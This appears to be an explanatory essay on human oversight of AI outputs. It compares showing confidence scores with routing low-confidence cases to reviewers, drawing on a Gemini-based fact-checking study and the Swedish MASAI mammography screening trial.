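A designer can display a confidence score beside every output, or use it to send only the doubtful outputs to a person, which is called routing. Routing works even if the overseer ignores or misreads the score. It also depends on the score's discrimination (how well it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones) rather than its calibration, as long as the designer sets the threshold from past results. The drawback is that nobody reviews the outputs that score above the threshold.

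### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied both uses with 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The AI system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

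The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The researchers also recruited 475 people online with no special training in fact-checking, and about five of them rated each sentence. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower for 280 sentences. On these the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so replacing the AI's verdicts with the human ones raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% in a later round, when reviewers saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

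| AI confidence | Sentences | AI alone | Low-confidence cases to unaided people | Low-confidence cases to people with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 205 | 168 |

Routing sent people 15% of the sentences, which contained 47% of the AI's errors. If the bell curves are equally wide, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, which is typical of language models on factual questions. But the other 125 errors were above the threshold and were not sent for review, so accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5% even if the reviewers had made no mistakes.

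A higher threshold would not have helped. Above 0.62, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority only about 82%. If people had decided those cases too, errors among them would have risen from 125 to about 290, or to about 210 using the higher accuracy an appendix gives for the human majority. At a threshold of about 0.74, routing was no longer more accurate than the AI alone. A higher threshold would help if people had a conclusive check, like the one in the chemical plant, because reviewing more cases would then remove errors and the only drawback would be the extra time.

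Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences. The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% is therefore probably slightly overstated.

### Does it help to show the score as well?

The researchers then tested what reviewers should see. They recruited raters from the same pool and divided them into ten groups, nine of which got some form of AI help. They spread first-round participants evenly across the groups. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Many figures are approximate because they are converted from the paper's regression estimates.

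| What raters saw from the AI | Right, all 280 sentences | Right, where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 61% |
| Search results | 69% | 61–65% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73% | 61–65% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 65% | 58% |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, but no verdict (two groups) | 69–71% | 53–57% |
| Verdict | 69–71% | 53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence | 68% | 53% |
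| Reasoning and verdict | 70% | 42% |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence | 69–71% | 46% |

Only the quotations reliably improved accuracy overall. In the last three rows of the table, people over-relied on the AI, doing reliably worse on its mistakes than people without help. In a follow-up that paid a bonus for accurate ratings, people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on the AI's mistakes.

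Raters' over-reliance on the AI seems to have come mostly from seeing its verdict and reasoning. The paper's summary attributes it to explanations, confidence and labels together, but the group results give little evidence that confidence contributed. When raters saw confidence without a verdict, the drop in accuracy on the AI's mistakes was not statistically reliable. Adding confidence to the verdict alone made little or no difference, and adding it to the reasoning and verdict was associated with slightly less over-reliance (46% right instead of 42%).

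Showing confidence also had little chance of helping in this experiment because every score in the comparison was between 0.5 and 0.62. Reviewers could see that the AI was unsure, but they could learn little about which of its verdicts to doubt most. Routing generally has this effect, because the scores carry little further information once they have been used to select the cases.

The closest to a direct comparison of display and routing comes from a further round in which people rated all 1,918 sentences. They did better with AI help than without it, but did not beat the AI's own 87.7%. Routing beat that figure whether or not the reviewers had AI help.

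### Practised reviewers

Many people in that last round had done the task before. Without help, individuals were now right about 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round, and about 74% of the low-confidence ones. When these more experienced people reviewed only the low-confidence cases, the accuracy over the whole set was:

| Help for the reviewers | Accuracy with routing |
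|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full display with confidence made individual reviewers reliably worse on the low-confidence cases (70.0% right instead of 74.1%).

The table also suggests that practice explains most of the difference between the 89.3% and the 91.3%, and that the quotations added little once people knew the task. The 89.3% came from beginners, while the 91.3% round was open to everyone who had taken part before. Individually, the reviewers with quotations were right about 75% of the low-confidence cases, hardly more than practised reviewers without help. Their round also had more ratings per sentence than the others, which makes a majority verdict more accurate. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that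 practice may be part of the explanation.

### One radiologist or two

Breast screening can use a milder form of routing. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI risk score can decide which ones need only one reader. A person still looks at every image, so a confident mistake by the AI still gets some human attention, though less than it would with two readers.

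The largest test is MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years.

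| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. That rate should rise if radiologists miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. It was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. It does narrowly rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so dropping most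 second readings is unlikely to cause many more cancers to be missed.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the percentage in the last row without benefiting anyone. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the number of lowest-grade early cancers did not increase.

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why most examinations can do without a second reader. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted the cancers found at each level of risk. They also cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of roughly 9% in a programme that finds about 5 per 1,000. The last column below assumes the same percentage increase at every score.

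| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 54,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | about 2,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | about 160 |

The assumption may be too pessimistic about the low scores, since cancers with those scores could be easier for one person to miss. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to justify a second reading for scores of 1 to 7. The choice is less obvious for scores of 8 and 9. Lowering the threshold to 8 would require about 14% more readings and might find three more cancers among 40,000 women.

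### Did the radiologists see the score?

Radiologists saw the score for every examination, in their work lists and on the screen with the images. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were instructed to read the images before turning the marks on.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to call back fewer healthy women with low scores, knowing that cancer was rare in that group, and to miss fewer cancers in women with high scores, knowing that it was common there. An ideal overseer shifts their threshold in the same way after each signal. MASAI therefore tested routing and display together, and we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

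The radiologists still used their own judgment. The system flagged 490 examinations as extremely high risk, and they were instructed to call back all of these women except in obvious false alarms. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false alarm rate as a sign that the display had caused no harmful automation bias. But that rate reflects only errors of commission. A radiologist who missed a cancer because the score was low would make an error of omission, which would show up among the interval cancers. The final count of interval cancers is also reassuring, though a rise among women with low scores could be hidden by a fall among the rest.

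Other trials used AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single radiologists read with AI support. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI support raised detection by 14% in AI-STREAM.

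MASAI's 29% gain does not establish that radiologists should both see the score and have it sort their work. Hernström and colleagues suggest that early access to the AI's information may explain their larger gain, but they also point to the different software. The Korean study also had a different starting point, since reading by one radiologist rather than two was already standard there. The review advises against combining the three results because the trials asked different questions.

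### Errors that nobody reviews

The main objection to routing is that it removes human attention from errors the AI is confident about. Mammography has a version of this problem even though someone reads every image. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. The score is much better at picking out cancers that radiologists already catch than those they miss, so most of the missed cancers would get only one reader. A newer version raised the figure for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% but left the figure for interval cancers practically unchanged. A hospital that judged the update by screen-detected cancers would see an improvement, even though almost no more of the interval cancers would go to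 a second reader.

One reply is to have people review a random sample of the cases above the threshold. In the fact-checking study, 100 such sentences would contain about 8 AI errors. Correcting them would remove only 6% of the unseen errors, so an audit, like random checks of red alarms, would be useful mainly for detecting a change in the AI's error rate above the threshold. If that rate doubled, the auditors would find about 15 errors instead of 8.

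However, the auditors have to be more accurate than the AI. Suppose the first-round raters, who were right 82% of the time, did the audit, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI about 23 of the 100 sentences, but the AI would be wrong in only 6 of those. The audit would make the AI look three times as unreliable as it is. Specially trained fact-checkers, like those who supplied the study's correct answers, could audit a small sample even if they were too expensive for routine review.

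Random audits work poorly when problems are rare. Among women with scores of 1 to 9 in MASAI, screening found about one cancer per 1,000 examinations. An auditor who reread 1,000 of these examinations would see about one such cancer, which the first reader would already have found. Following up interval cancers gives a much better measure, but it takes two years, and the hospital may have changed its software by then. Lång and colleagues say that any programme that adopts AI needs a system to monitor its performance. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

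Programmes also need to monitor the threshold. The manufacturer had set the software to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it. If a tenth had received it, radiologists would have done about 1,500 more second readings. Whether those readings would have been worthwhile depends on how many cancers the examinations contained. A programme that monitored only its workload would not notice that the threshold had moved.

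### Practice and a harder mix of cases

People who review less may also lose skill. In the fact-checking study, individual accuracy rose by almost 8 percentage points between the first and last rounds, which shows how much practice can matter. A reviewer who sees only a small share of cases would gain experience more slowly and may see few ordinary cases to compare the strange ones with.

But routing doesn't have to reduce experience of the cases that matter. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 208 of the cancers found with AI were read by two radiologists and the other 36 by one, for a total of 452 readings. In the comparison group, all 203 cancers were read by two radiologists, for a total of 406. The radiologists with AI did far fewer readings overall but looked at cancers slightly more often, so the practice they lost was with normal images.

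MASAI can't show whether skills decline in the long run, because the radiologists kept working without AI about half the time. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, so it is unclear where beginners would get that experience if a whole programme switched to AI.

Routing also changes how often reviewers should expect the AI to be wrong. In the fact-checking study, the AI misjudged 12% of all the sentences but 40% of those it would send to people. Reviewers who don't know this may trust its verdicts too much at first, and later conclude that the whole system is bad. Their own accuracy will also appear to fall. The human majority judged 81% of all the sentences correctly but 71% of the low-confidence ones, so a manager who compared accuracy before and after routing would see a 10-point drop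 even though the reviewers had not become less capable.

Radiologists reading the low-scoring examinations may instead stop expecting cancer because it is so rare among them, and people searching for targets tend to miss a larger share when there are fewer to find. The MASAI researchers encouraged some of this drop in expectation to reduce false alarms. A programme could counter it by mixing in past examinations with known results, including some low-scoring cancers. These would keep radiologists in practice and show how often they miss such cancers, without a two-year wait.

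For reviewers of doubtful cases, the kind of help they get matters more than the confidence score. On low-confidence sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was advising, so following its verdict often meant making a mistake. Quotations from sources gave less experienced reviewers evidence to judge for themselves, but they also slowed the work, and experienced reviewers did about as well without them. A designer may want to offer quotations to new reviewers and test from time to time whether they still help.
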